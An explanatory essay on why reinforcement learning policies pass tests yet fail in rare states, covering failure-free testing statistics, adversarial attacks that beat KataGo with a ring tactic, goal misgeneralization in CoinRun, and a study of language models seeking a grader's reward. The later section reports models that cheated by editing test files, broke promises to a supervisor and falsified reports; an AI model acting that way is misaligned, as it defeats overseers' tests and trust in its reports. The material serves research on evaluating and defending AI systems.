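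Fixing faults as they appear doesn't shorten the wait enough. In one program that Butler and Finelli discuss, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aviation target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini explain that frequent faults tend to appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

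They reach the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which update a prior belief about the failure rate with the test results. For an observer with no prior opinion, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failure has a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running for another t hours without failure. After 1,000 hours without failure, the program therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000, but only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of running for another million.

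#### Faster tests

Butler and Finelli accepted that running a simulator faster than real time can shorten testing for slow systems. If a system receives one input a day and testing one input takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 1.3 years. They didn't think it would help with flight control, which handles ten or more inputs a second.

Computers have become far cheaper since then, and many reinforcement learning policies already have a fast simulator. Running 3 billion episodes without a failure would support a claim of at most one failure in a billion episodes. If each episode takes a hundredth of a second to simulate, this would take about a year on one processor, or eight hours on 1,000. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability… – 20 years on*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that simulation on cheaper computers has moved the limits, and deny that they ever proposed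 a fixed number beyond which testing is useless. But they argue that other doubts then matter more than the number of episodes, such as whether the test equipment and the program that decides what counts as a failure are completely trustworthy. With 3 billion simulated episodes, the main doubt is probably about the simulator.

#### Prior evidence

Another reply is that evaluators rarely start from ignorance, and they need less testing if they already have good reasons to trust a system. But as *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) points out, when testing produces few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior. That paper uses conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a partial belief and the method takes the least favorable prior consistent with it. In one example of such a belief, from *Assessing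 Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), the assessor is 80% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a policy never fails, and wants to be 95% sure that it fails at most once in 10,000 episodes. The least favorable prior puts the other 10% of belief on rates just above 1 in 10,000, because these are the unacceptable rates most likely to survive a clean test. After n clean episodes, the assessor's remaining doubt is

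$$\frac{0.1\,(1-0.0001)^n}{0.9 + 0.1\,(1-0.0001)^n}$$

This falls to 5% at about 7,500 episodes. An assessor who starts only 50% sure needs about 29,400, nearly as many as the 30,000 that the formula without a prior requires.

So prior evidence can save a lot of testing, but only for someone who can justify being 90% sure. Littlewood and Strigini list the usual grounds for such confidence, including a simple design, small changes to a trusted product and a good record with similar products. They found each weaker for software than for mechanical engineering. Even if a development method had succeeded in ten out of ten projects, an observer with no prior opinion would give it a one-in-12 chance of failing on the next.

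There is even less basis for prior confidence in a neural network policy, because nobody designed its rules and a small change to the weights can open a gap like the one in the braking network. A formal proof covering part of the policy's behavior could justify some prior confidence. If the policy is supported only by good scores, a prior confidence of 90% would be hard to defend.

A more modest approach is to deploy in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a scheme in which the developer limits the risk at first, and safe operation gradually supports stronger predictions over a limited future period. This doesn't prove a very low failure rate before deployment either. The first users face a less certain risk, but the developer limits how many of them there are.

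### What the count assumes

All of these calculations treat the episodes as independent draws. In a simulator, an evaluator can make them independent by giving every episode a fresh random start, as GS and colleagues did, but this is easy to get wrong. If a tester runs 100 episodes in each of 30 warehouse layouts, and whether the cart crashes depends only on the layout, then 3,000 episodes without a crash amount to 30 independent tests. The upper limit is then 9.5% instead of 0.1%. Road tests have a similar problem, because one trip resembles the next. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) address it by adding a separate probability that a run will fail if the previous one did.

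The limit also applies only to the test distribution, and a mismatch with real use can make it worthless. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) proposes giving partial weight to earlier failure-free driving when an autonomous vehicle moves to a different but related environment. The assessor still has to decide how much weight to give it.

The limit also depends on how many failures the detector catches. If it detects only half of all collisions, n clean episodes support an upper limit of 6/n on the collision rate instead of 3/n. If it never detects a certain kind of failure, such as a wheel running over someone's foot, no number of clean episodes can limit the estimated rate of that failure.

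Finally, the policy must stay the same throughout the test. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires this if test results are to support a reliability claim. If a policy fails at episode 20,000 of a planned 30,000 and the developer retrains it, the count restarts at zero, because training can change every weight and the new network may behave differently in any situation. Littlewood and Strigini argue that repairing ordinary software can likewise introduce a new fault, with no limit to how much worse it could be. They see no way to regain confidence except another long run without failures.

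Choosing between versions of a policy causes a related problem. Suppose a developer has 20 versions that each fail in 3% of episodes, and tests each one for 100 episodes. There is a 62% chance that at least one version will show no failures, and the developer will probably pick that one. *RLDISCOVER* guards against such luck by testing its winning algorithms again and reporting the new scores, which were slightly lower than the original ones on seven of nine tasks. The developer should likewise test the chosen version on new episodes, and use only those to estimate its failure rate.

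## Why do highly skilled policies still fail in odd states?

A skilled policy can have a low average failure rate and still fail often in odd states. The agent trains only on the states it visits, which its own actions largely determine, so it gets a lot of practice in common states and almost none in odd ones.

Suppose a cart makes 100 million decisions in training. A blocked aisle that comes up once in 1,000 decisions gives it about 100,000 chances to learn. A pallet lying across two aisles, which comes up once in 100 million decisions, gives it about one. Standard evaluation is also biased toward common states. A test of 1,000 episodes with 200 decisions each would include the blocked aisle about 200 times, but would have only a 0.2% chance of including the pallet.

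As a policy becomes more skilled, it may also train on a narrower range of states. Early in training, a cart bumps into shelves and has to back out of corners. Once it has learned to keep to the middle of the aisle, it rarely ends up in a corner again, and later updates to the weights may change what it would do in one. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) similarly argue that when programs learn a game by playing against themselves, training tends to find and remove the weaknesses that are easy to discover. Failures therefore become rarer as skill grows, but those that remain tend to occur in states that neither training nor ordinary testing reaches.

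### Simple mazes that defeat good navigators

A highly skilled policy can fail in an odd state even when that state is simple. In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues studied agents that find their way to a goal in computer-generated 3D mazes, using a first-person view. On average, the agents did as well as humans. The researchers then searched for layouts that would make the agents' scores as low as possible. They found mazes in which the agents failed to reach the goal at all, including some surprisingly simple ones.

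*Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) reports that random sampling almost never produced a maze where the agents were likely to fail. But when the researchers took mazes that a search for failures had found and removed many of the walls, the agents still failed in most attempts. A maze with fewer walls has fewer dead ends, so complexity can't explain the failures. The result also suggests that the bad mazes form clusters of similar layouts.

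Ruderman and colleagues found that in mazes where one agent failed, others also failed, including agents with a significantly different network architecture. The cause was therefore unlikely to be an accident in one network's weights. The agents may all have lacked practice with the same kinds of layout, although the shared failures alone don't prove that.

When failures transfer between policies, one policy is less useful as a backup for another. If two navigators each fail in one maze in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both will fail in only one maze in a million, but if they fail in the same mazes, the backup adds nothing. Transfer can help a tester who has only black-box access to a vendor's policy, because the tester can search for failures on a similar policy and then try them on the vendor's.

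### Solving the harder case and failing the easier one

When an agent fails to find its way out of a nearly empty maze, a person can see that it should have succeeded. In other situations, it often isn't clear whether the policy was at fault. A car may be unable to avoid a crash because of the traffic around it, and a walking robot may already be too off balance for any movement to keep it upright. To tell avoidable failures from unavoidable ones, a tester would seem to need the best possible policy, which nobody has.

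Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, found a way to identify avoidable failures without knowing the best decisions, by comparing two versions of a situation. Suppose a car on a two-lane highway gets through heavy traffic without a crash. The tester removes one of the cars ahead, leaves everything else the same and runs the policy again. If the car now crashes, the crash was avoidable, because the decisions that worked in the heavier traffic would still have worked.

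When the environment is random, a failure in the easier version might be bad luck. In the highway simulator, for example, other cars can enter or leave at random. The simplest solution is to fix the random numbers, so that both runs have the same traffic apart from the removed car. A crash in the easier version then proves that some other series of decisions would have succeeded in that traffic. It doesn't prove that the policy was unwise, since a decision that turns out badly in one run could still be the best choice on average.

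The researchers tested policies for three simulated tasks, all of which earned good average scores:

| Task | Average score | Approximate best score | How the tester makes it easier | Avoidable failures found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway driving | 21 | 30 | removes a car | 71 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 175 | 200 | lowers the ground | 59 |
| Walking on two legs | 302 | just over 300 | smooths the ground | 13 |

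The last column is an average over eight runs of up to 24 hours each, with the random numbers fixed. The tester collected varied states by taking random walks through each simulator. When the policy failed from one of these states, the tester tried up to 500 slightly harder versions, looking for one that the policy could solve. Highway driving was simple enough for the researchers to calculate exactly how many of the collected states led to avoidable failures. The average was 80, so the method found nearly 90% of them. The researchers also tried slightly easier versions of states that the policy had solved, which exposed many more failures.

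In the landing task, Eniser and colleagues used a search to check the states from which the lander crashed, and found that at least half of the crashes were unavoidable. Simply counting crashes would therefore overstate the policy's faults.

The paper also tests a method that compares average failure rates, each estimated from 50 runs, instead of fixing the random numbers. This method is less reliable. Suppose the policy's true failure rate is 10% both in a given state and in all 500 harder versions of it, perhaps because the added car is too far away to matter. Each harder version has a 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, chance of showing no failures in 50 runs. The chance that at least one of the 500 shows none is 92%, and the tester would then report a mistake that the policy had not made. The paper leaves a proper statistical treatment to future work.

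A tester also has to know which version is easier. Removing a car or postponing a deadline clearly makes a task easier, but other tasks may have no such obvious change. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (2023) shows how to construct pairs of easier and harder versions automatically in classical planning, where the tester has a complete formal description of what each action does. Many reinforcement learning environments come only as a simulator, without such a description.

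#### Easier Atari games

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, applied a similar idea to whole games. They edited the memory of Atari video games to produce variations, most of them easier than the original. In *Freeway*, for example, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and the variation stops all the cars. The *Kangaroo* variation removes the monkeys and the coconuts they throw.

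The researchers also recruited more than 120 people. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 and then played a variation for 15. Average human scores rose clearly in 13 of the 15 games. The agents had trained on 200 million frames of the original games, but most of their scores fell sharply. Even IMPALA, which did best among the algorithms that learn directly from the screen, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games.

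The comparison is a little unfair to the agents, because the people could keep learning while they played the variations and the agents could not. IMPALA's average across the variations was also still above expert human level, so a large drop did not always mean poor play. But being unable to learn during play does little to explain why an agent cannot cross a road of parked cars. Part of the explanation is that some agents had learned a rule that fitted the original game only by coincidence.

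### Opponents that beat KataGo without playing well

The board game Go is a demanding test of the idea that enough skill removes such failures. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The best programs have been far stronger than any human for years. They learn mostly by playing against themselves, which is called self-play, so their training opponent always plays to win.

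Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead through possible continuations. The number of visits is roughly how many positions the search examines before each move. The researchers estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is much stronger than the best human players.

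Their method goes back to Gleave and colleagues, who in 2020 trained agents to defeat other agents in simulated robot contests. The attacker could not tamper with its victim's sensors or controls, so it learned to move its own simulated body in ways that led the victim to act badly. Those victims were not superhuman, however, and small changes in their actions were often enough to make them lose.

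Wang and colleagues trained an attacker network by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network about any position but had no access to its weights. An untrained attacker would lose every game against full-strength KataGo and learn little, so the researchers started with early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the attacker improved.

The first attacker learned to exploit the end of the game. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed too early, while some of the attacker's stones still stood in territory that KataGo had nearly won. Under the scoring rules KataGo used, it got no points for that territory. The attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 of its next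 games.

A second attacker, trained against the repaired program, found a more serious weakness. It lures KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones around some of the attacker's stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and captures the whole group, which decides the game. KataGo could usually have saved the ring by responding in time, but for most of the game its network estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

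This attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo with 4,096 visits per move. It lost to human amateurs, so it could not have beaten KataGo by playing better Go. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, far too much for anyone to find the weakness by casual experiment.

More search helped KataGo only a little. The attacker still won 82% of games when KataGo used a million visits per move and 72% when it used ten million, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Each figure comes from 50 games, so chance could explain the difference.

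Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, help explain why lookahead search doesn't solve the problem. They took positions from recorded games and added one or two stones that made no real difference, according to a stronger search. In 58% of the games they used from AlphaGo Zero, an earlier Go program, they found two such stones that made KataGo, with 50 simulations of lookahead, choose a losing move. In one position, the right move would have killed a large white group, but KataGo saved four of its own stones instead. KataGo's search uses the network's probabilities to choose which moves to examine, and the right move's probability was so low that the search never discovered its value. Amateur players who reviewed the examples agreed in 90% of cases that KataGo's move was obviously inferior.

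#### Other programs and human players

The attacker had trained only against KataGo, but it also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low partly because the attacker planned its moves as if its opponent were KataGo.

People were much better at transferring the attack. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without computer help. The expert even won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone. Other players have since used the ring to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai. The programs therefore misjudge ring-shaped groups in general, not just after one exact sequence of moves, and a person can learn to exploit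 this.

#### Why ordinary games had not exposed it

KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had used it as a training partner, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the ring before. A strong human who wants to beat KataGo tries to play good moves, while the attacker's moves are mostly bad and make sense only to a player who already knows that KataGo will fail to defend the ring.

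Self-play probably failed to expose the weakness for a related reason, which is that both sides use the same network. If the network rates a ring as safe, the ring's owner does not defend it and the opponent does not attack it. The ring survives, the owner wins, and training reinforces the error.

Match results could not have ruled out the weakness. ELF OpenGo, for instance, won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. By the formula for a clean test, its loss rate against such opponents is therefore at most about 14%. But even 20,000 wins against professionals would not have put a limit on its loss rate against players who knew about the ring.

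### Attempts to repair Go programs

A novice can learn to defend against the ring, but KataGo remained vulnerable to a version of it even after training. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which the attack was already under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved program, and it won 47% of games against a network from May 2023, using a slightly different ring.

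Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and added two defences of their own. One was an arms race in which they trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds, with the defender playing 18% of its games in each round against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. By the end, the defender could beat all the attackers from earlier rounds. The researchers then tested it against the last attacker in the series and against a new one that had never met the earlier defenders.

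| Program under attack | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | new version of the ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds | ring from the last attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Defender after nine rounds | ring from the new attacker | 512 | 81% |

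In the "gift" attack, which was a new discovery, the attacker leads KataGo to give away two stones in a position where KataGo then needs to capture one back. The rule against repeating an earlier position forbids that capture, so a group that KataGo had effectively killed survives. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves.

The other defence was a different kind of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board and so might have trouble recognizing a large ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a program of professional strength that used a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, but attackers beat it with rings too. The researchers now consider self-play the more likely cause of the weakness.

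The repairs did help. The new attacker became less effective against the nine-round defender as the defender searched more, and the attacks on KataGo's later versions won less often than the original attack's 97%. Each repair protected the program from the attacks it had trained on, but variations that look almost the same to a human still worked. The attackers also still took little computing power to train compared with the defences, with the new one using less than 5% of what the nine-round defender used.

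The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the tests do not show whether the versions people use in 2026 still lose to the ring. To find out, a developer would need to train new attackers against the current version, because wins against old attackers have never been a reliable sign that a network will beat new ones.

### Does it matter that an opponent made the state?

The ring arises from legal moves by both players and wins by an ordinary capture, so it avoids two criticisms that Go researchers have made of each other's attacks. Both criticisms reflect the reasonable objection that a determined search will find some way to make any policy fail, and that many of the situations it finds would never occur otherwise. Wang and colleagues point out that the extra stones in the positions of Lan and colleagues are unrealistic, because KataGo's network also receives the recent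 moves, which now include a poor move that KataGo would not have chosen. An attacker who could choose KataGo's moves would have easier ways to win. Lan and colleagues object that the early-passing attack depends on an unusual scoring rule, and that the attacker would lose under the usual way of counting.

The objection is strong when a policy has no opponent, as with a warehouse cart, because nobody rearranges the shelves to confuse it. The importance of a bad state then depends on how often it occurs in deployment, which a search that finds the state does not measure. A developer with limited time may do better to fix a failure that happens every week than one that requires a shelf arrangement no warehouse would use.

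But a very unlikely state can still occur in natural use. A cart that makes 20 decisions a second makes 72,000 an hour. If one decision in a billion puts it in a dangerous state, a single cart will reach that state about once in 14,000 hours, and a fleet of 1,000 carts will reach it about once every 14 hours. Kohli and colleagues stress that failures also arise without any adversary. Their simplified mazes are examples, since an almost empty maze is not contrived. The highway failures also involved ordinary traffic, with one car fewer than the policy could handle.

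A tester can make a search more relevant by restricting it to plausible situations. Kuutti and colleagues, for example, limited the speed and acceleration of the car used to provoke collisions. But the tester may misjudge what is plausible and exclude states that occur in practice, such as during a stocktake.

How often a failure occurs by chance matters much less if someone can gain from causing it. Before the attack on KataGo, rings that it failed to defend were so rare in ordinary games that nobody is known to have exploited one. Once the attack was public, any player who had learned it could produce such a ring on purpose. KataGo went from losing almost no games against those players to losing more than half, although its weights had not changed. A trading policy faces a similar risk because its competitors profit from its mistakes and will look for ways to cause them.

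Keeping the policy secret offers limited protection. The expert who beat KataGo on the public server could not see the network's weights or output there and had learned the attack from games against another copy. Wang and colleagues warn that an attacker could likewise develop an attack on an open program and use it against a closed one.

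## Can a policy pass every test and still follow the wrong rule?

The Atari agents that could not cross a road of parked cars had earned high scores in the original game. Those scores did not show which rule the agents followed, because more than one rule could have produced them. Philosophers of science call this problem underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits several explanations and does not show which one is true.

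Suppose a cart's sensor distinguishes 20 distances, and the policy either brakes or doesn't at each one. That allows 2^20, or about a million, different rules. An evaluator who tests 15 of the distances and sees the right action every time has ruled out all but 2^5 = 32 rules, and 31 of these make a mistake at one or more of the five untested distances. Repeating the same 15 tests would not rule out any more.

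Training has the same difficulty, as the two versions of the braking network showed. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) explains that the rule a training run produces depends partly on chance and partly on inductive biases, the tendency of the network and the learning method to arrive at some rules more readily than others.

A wrong rule can be simple and work perfectly well throughout training, unlike the braking network's strange rule with a gap in it. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied such rules in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In a new situation, an agent following one keeps its skills but uses them to reach the wrong thing. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, to distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or acts at random. The word "goal" describes only the agent's behavior. Under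 Shah and colleagues' definition, the network doesn't have to represent a goal.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game, to test how well agents perform on new levels. The agent starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle ends the episode, and the coin is the only source of reward. A computer generates the levels, so an agent can train on many of them and then face others that were not in its training set.

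Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. In every level, the coin lay at the right-hand end next to a wall. The agent learned to reach it reliably and would have scored highly in a standard evaluation on levels of the same kind. But "go to the coin" and "go right" produce the same behavior in all of these levels. When the researchers moved the coin to a random reachable place, the agent generally ran past it and carried on to the end. The reward function was correct, since it rewarded only reaching the coin.

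Even a test with moved coins can mislead someone who looks only at the score. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It got the coin in 59.1% of them, a score that a slightly clumsy coin-seeking agent could get. But a script that only moved right, with random jumps, got the coin in 55.5%, because the coin often lies on the way. The researchers thought it plausible that the agent's small advantage came from avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. When they watched it play, they saw it jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

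Shah and colleagues also checked this by making the coin invisible to an agent that had trained with the coin at the end of the level. Its average reward hardly changed. In Langosco and colleagues' version, the agent missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin may have influenced its path somewhat.

#### Narrowing down the rule

The agent might have learned a different wrong rule, "go to the wall" instead of "go right", because the coin had always been next to a wall. To test this, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached this wall in 114 episodes and went through it every time. By the formula for a clean test, it would stop at the wall in at most 2.6% of such episodes. This is good evidence against "go to the wall", but the experiment can only reject a rival rule that somebody has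 thought of.

The training method, PPO, also trains a critic, the part of the network that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was beside the wall, and on average a coin's presence made no discernible difference to them. So the same rewards had trained one part of the agent to value being beside the wall and another to tend to move right.

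Sometimes the training data don't determine which rule is right. In another experiment, the researchers trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 cases. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the designer wanted the agent to seek lines or yellow things, and the training reward was the same under either goal.

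#### Moving the coin during training

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and higher shares reduced it further. Shah and colleagues placed the coin at random within the last fifth of each level, and their agent learned to find coins anywhere in the level.

The amount of variation needed depends on the task. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach cheese in the upper right corner. They then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner and enlarged the region in steps. The agents kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large, even though the corner was by then an unreliable guide to the cheese. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn a substitute for the intended goal when the substitute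 is simpler to recognize or gives more frequent feedback.

These repairs work only if the developer knows which feature to vary. Shah and colleagues discuss training several networks and asking a human to decide whenever the networks disagree, which would reveal some ambiguities without anyone guessing them in advance. But Langosco and colleagues got the same behavior from several random seeds. If every network has learned to go right, the networks will agree even when going right is wrong, and the human will not be consulted.

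Armstrong and colleagues, some of whom work for a company that sells AI safety methods, tried to expose the ambiguity with a proprietary algorithm. It compared the training levels with 50 new levels in which the coin had moved, without receiving any reward in the new ones, and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A human then chose between them, which supplied information that 100,000 training levels had not. After further training with the chosen function, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels. But someone still had to think of moving the coin, because the algorithm needed those levels to find the ambiguity.

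### A partner that leads the wrong way

Researchers moved CoinRun's coin to find out which rule the agent had learned, and they designed many similar examples of the effect. Shah and colleagues also describe a case that arose in an agent other researchers had built for a different purpose. The agent moves through a simulated landscape full of obstacles and has to visit colored spheres in an order that changes from episode to episode. It earns a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, a partner program often visited the spheres in the correct order, and in some episodes it disappeared partway through. The agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the order after the partner had gone, although following itself earned no reward.

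The rules "visit the spheres in the correct order" and "do what the partner does" produce the same path as long as the partner follows the correct order. Shah and colleagues replaced the partner with one that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent followed it and received repeated penalties. Its inputs included its past rewards, so in principle it could have noticed the mistake and explored for itself.

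The agent scored far below a policy that acts at random, which would usually earn 0 or 1. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map and did nothing coherent. The agent could still navigate when it followed the wrong partner, so it did more damage than it would have by breaking down.

It is not clear how often training produces rules like this. Shah and colleagues say that their examples are little help in estimating the frequency, because they designed many of them to show the effect. Researchers are still studying how to predict an agent's behavior in new situations from its training history and its behavior in familiar ones (*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

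### Pleasing the grader or serving the user

The same ambiguity arises when developers use reinforcement learning to train a language model. An automated grader scores the model's answers, for instance by running tests on its code. As long as the grader rewards what users and developers want, a model that tries to satisfy the grader will give the same answers as one that tries to serve them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the first tendency reward-seeking and gives the example of a model that was asked for a random odd number. The model's input also included stray text describing a grader that rewarded even numbers, and it answered 4.

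In CoinRun, moving the coin was enough to separate the two rules. Separating the grader from the user was harder, because models may distrust what their instructions say about the grader or treat it as a test. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), describes how the researchers instead changed the models' beliefs through further training.

Take the choice between single and double quotation marks in Python code, which makes no difference to what the program does. The researchers generated thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which OpenAI's grader prefers double quotation marks and users prefer single ones. They trained one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents in which the preferences were the other way round. The documents described only what each party wanted, never how an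 AI model behaves, so the model could not simply imitate them. Both copies then did the same programming tasks, and the researchers compared how often they used double quotation marks:

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}(\text{grader wants double, users single}) - \text{rate}(\text{grader wants single, users double})$$

For example, if the first copy uses double quotation marks 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in favor of the grader. A negative gap would mean the model favors users, and a gap of zero would mean it favors neither.

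A test can show which of two parties a model is trying to please only if the parties want different things. In early trials, the researchers changed the model's beliefs about one party at a time, and the models assumed that other parties shared that party's preference. One model, after reading that EU law required a certain style, concluded that OpenAI's leadership must want it too. Likewise, a model that adopts the grader's style may be trying to serve users, assuming they share the grader's taste.

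#### Checking the measure

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models whose tendencies they knew. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, it found that the copy trained to please users slightly favored the grader. The researchers attribute this more to the copy's training than to the method, partly because the original model already favored the grader.

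They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained separately with a reward for passing coding tests. Both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. On short tasks, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b had an average grader gap of 86 points on one aspect of style, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, whose tendency to cheat was weaker, the gap rose only from 2 to 15.

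#### Early and late stages of training

The main experiment used four stages from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model, without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's advantage over each of three other parties (users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law) grew from the early to the late stages. The gap changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two of those other parties. The grader's advantage grew clearly on two of the four main sets of tasks, but results were mixed on the other two.

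Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete its programming task only with it. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and a leadership that demanded honesty. The other set described a grader that rewarded honesty and a leadership that demanded finishing the task. The table shows how often the model broke its promise in about 300 attempts per condition.

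| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

An evaluator who tested only the late-stage copy that broke its promise 9% of the time might conclude that the model was fairly honest. Reversing the two parties' preferences was enough to make the other copy, from the same stage, break its promise in most attempts. The pattern was similar in a second task, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports.

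The difference between the columns is more informative than the percentages. Both sets of documents made the early-stage model break promises much less often than it originally did, probably because they discussed honesty so much. The evidence is also limited to a single training run of one model family, on mostly short tasks. The researchers had to adjust their documents and training procedure many times to get reliable results, so finding no difference between the columns for a new model might mean only that the method had failed to change that model's beliefs.

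Moving the coin in a few training levels worked in CoinRun because it made "go right" earn less reward than "go to the coin". A similar remedy may not work here, because every training task has a grader, and a model that predicts the grader correctly will earn full reward however varied the tasks are. Højmark and colleagues argue that training then cannot penalize the reward-seeking rule. Their test also required retraining the model, which a client with black-box access cannot do.

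### How wrong can an estimate from random tests be?

In CoinRun, the two rules called for different behavior only on levels that never occurred in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes such a shift by the share of levels on which the intended goal and its substitute call for different behavior, which is α in training and β in deployment. The paper focuses mainly on cases where α is close to zero and β is close to one.

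Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, uses a similar pair of numbers to calculate how badly test results can mislead. Suppose a policy behaves differently under some condition, such as snow on the road. The condition holds in a share ε of the tests and a larger share δ of real use. Each run has a loss between 0 and 1, and L is the difference between the average loss with the condition and without it. A tester runs m random tests, sees only what the policy does, and estimates the average loss in real use. However the tester calculates this estimate, there is a policy for which the expected error is at least

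$$\frac{\delta L}{4}\,(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

Take a condition that holds in one test in 100,000 (ε = 0.00001) and in a fifth of real use (δ = 0.2), and suppose the policy always fails under it and never otherwise (L = 1). After 10,000 tests, the bound is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 1}{4} \times 0.99999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.05 \times 0.905 \approx 0.045$$

In the worst case, the estimate of the failure rate will therefore be wrong by at least 4.5 percentage points on average. The tester has probably seen 10,000 runs without a failure, which by the earlier formula supports an upper limit of 0.03%, but that limit applies only to the test distribution.

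#### The argument with two policies

The proof compares two policies. The safe one never fails, so its failure rate in use is 0. The unsafe one acts identically except in snow, where it always fails, so its failure rate in use is 0.2.

The chance that none of the 10,000 tests involves snow is 90.5%. If none does, the two policies produce the same results, so the tester has no basis for giving them different estimates. An estimate of 0 would be right for the safe policy and wrong by 0.2 for the unsafe one. An estimate of 0.1 would be wrong by 0.1 for both.

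Srivastava then considers only whether the estimate is on the wrong side of the midpoint, 0.1. If the tester is equally likely to be facing either policy and the results are the same for both, the estimate will be on the wrong side at least half the time. The overall chance is at least 0.905/2, or about 0.45, and each such mistake means an error of at least 0.1, so the expected error is at least about 0.045. This is an average over the two policies, so the expected error must be at least that large for one of them.

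The true minimum is higher. When the results are the same, the two policies' errors add up to at least 0.2, so they average at least 0.1. Multiplying by 0.905 gives a bound of about 0.09, twice Srivastava's figure.

#### The effect of more tests

The bound shrinks once the tester has run enough tests to expect some snow:

| Random tests | Chance that none involves snow | Bound on the expected error |
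|---|---|---|
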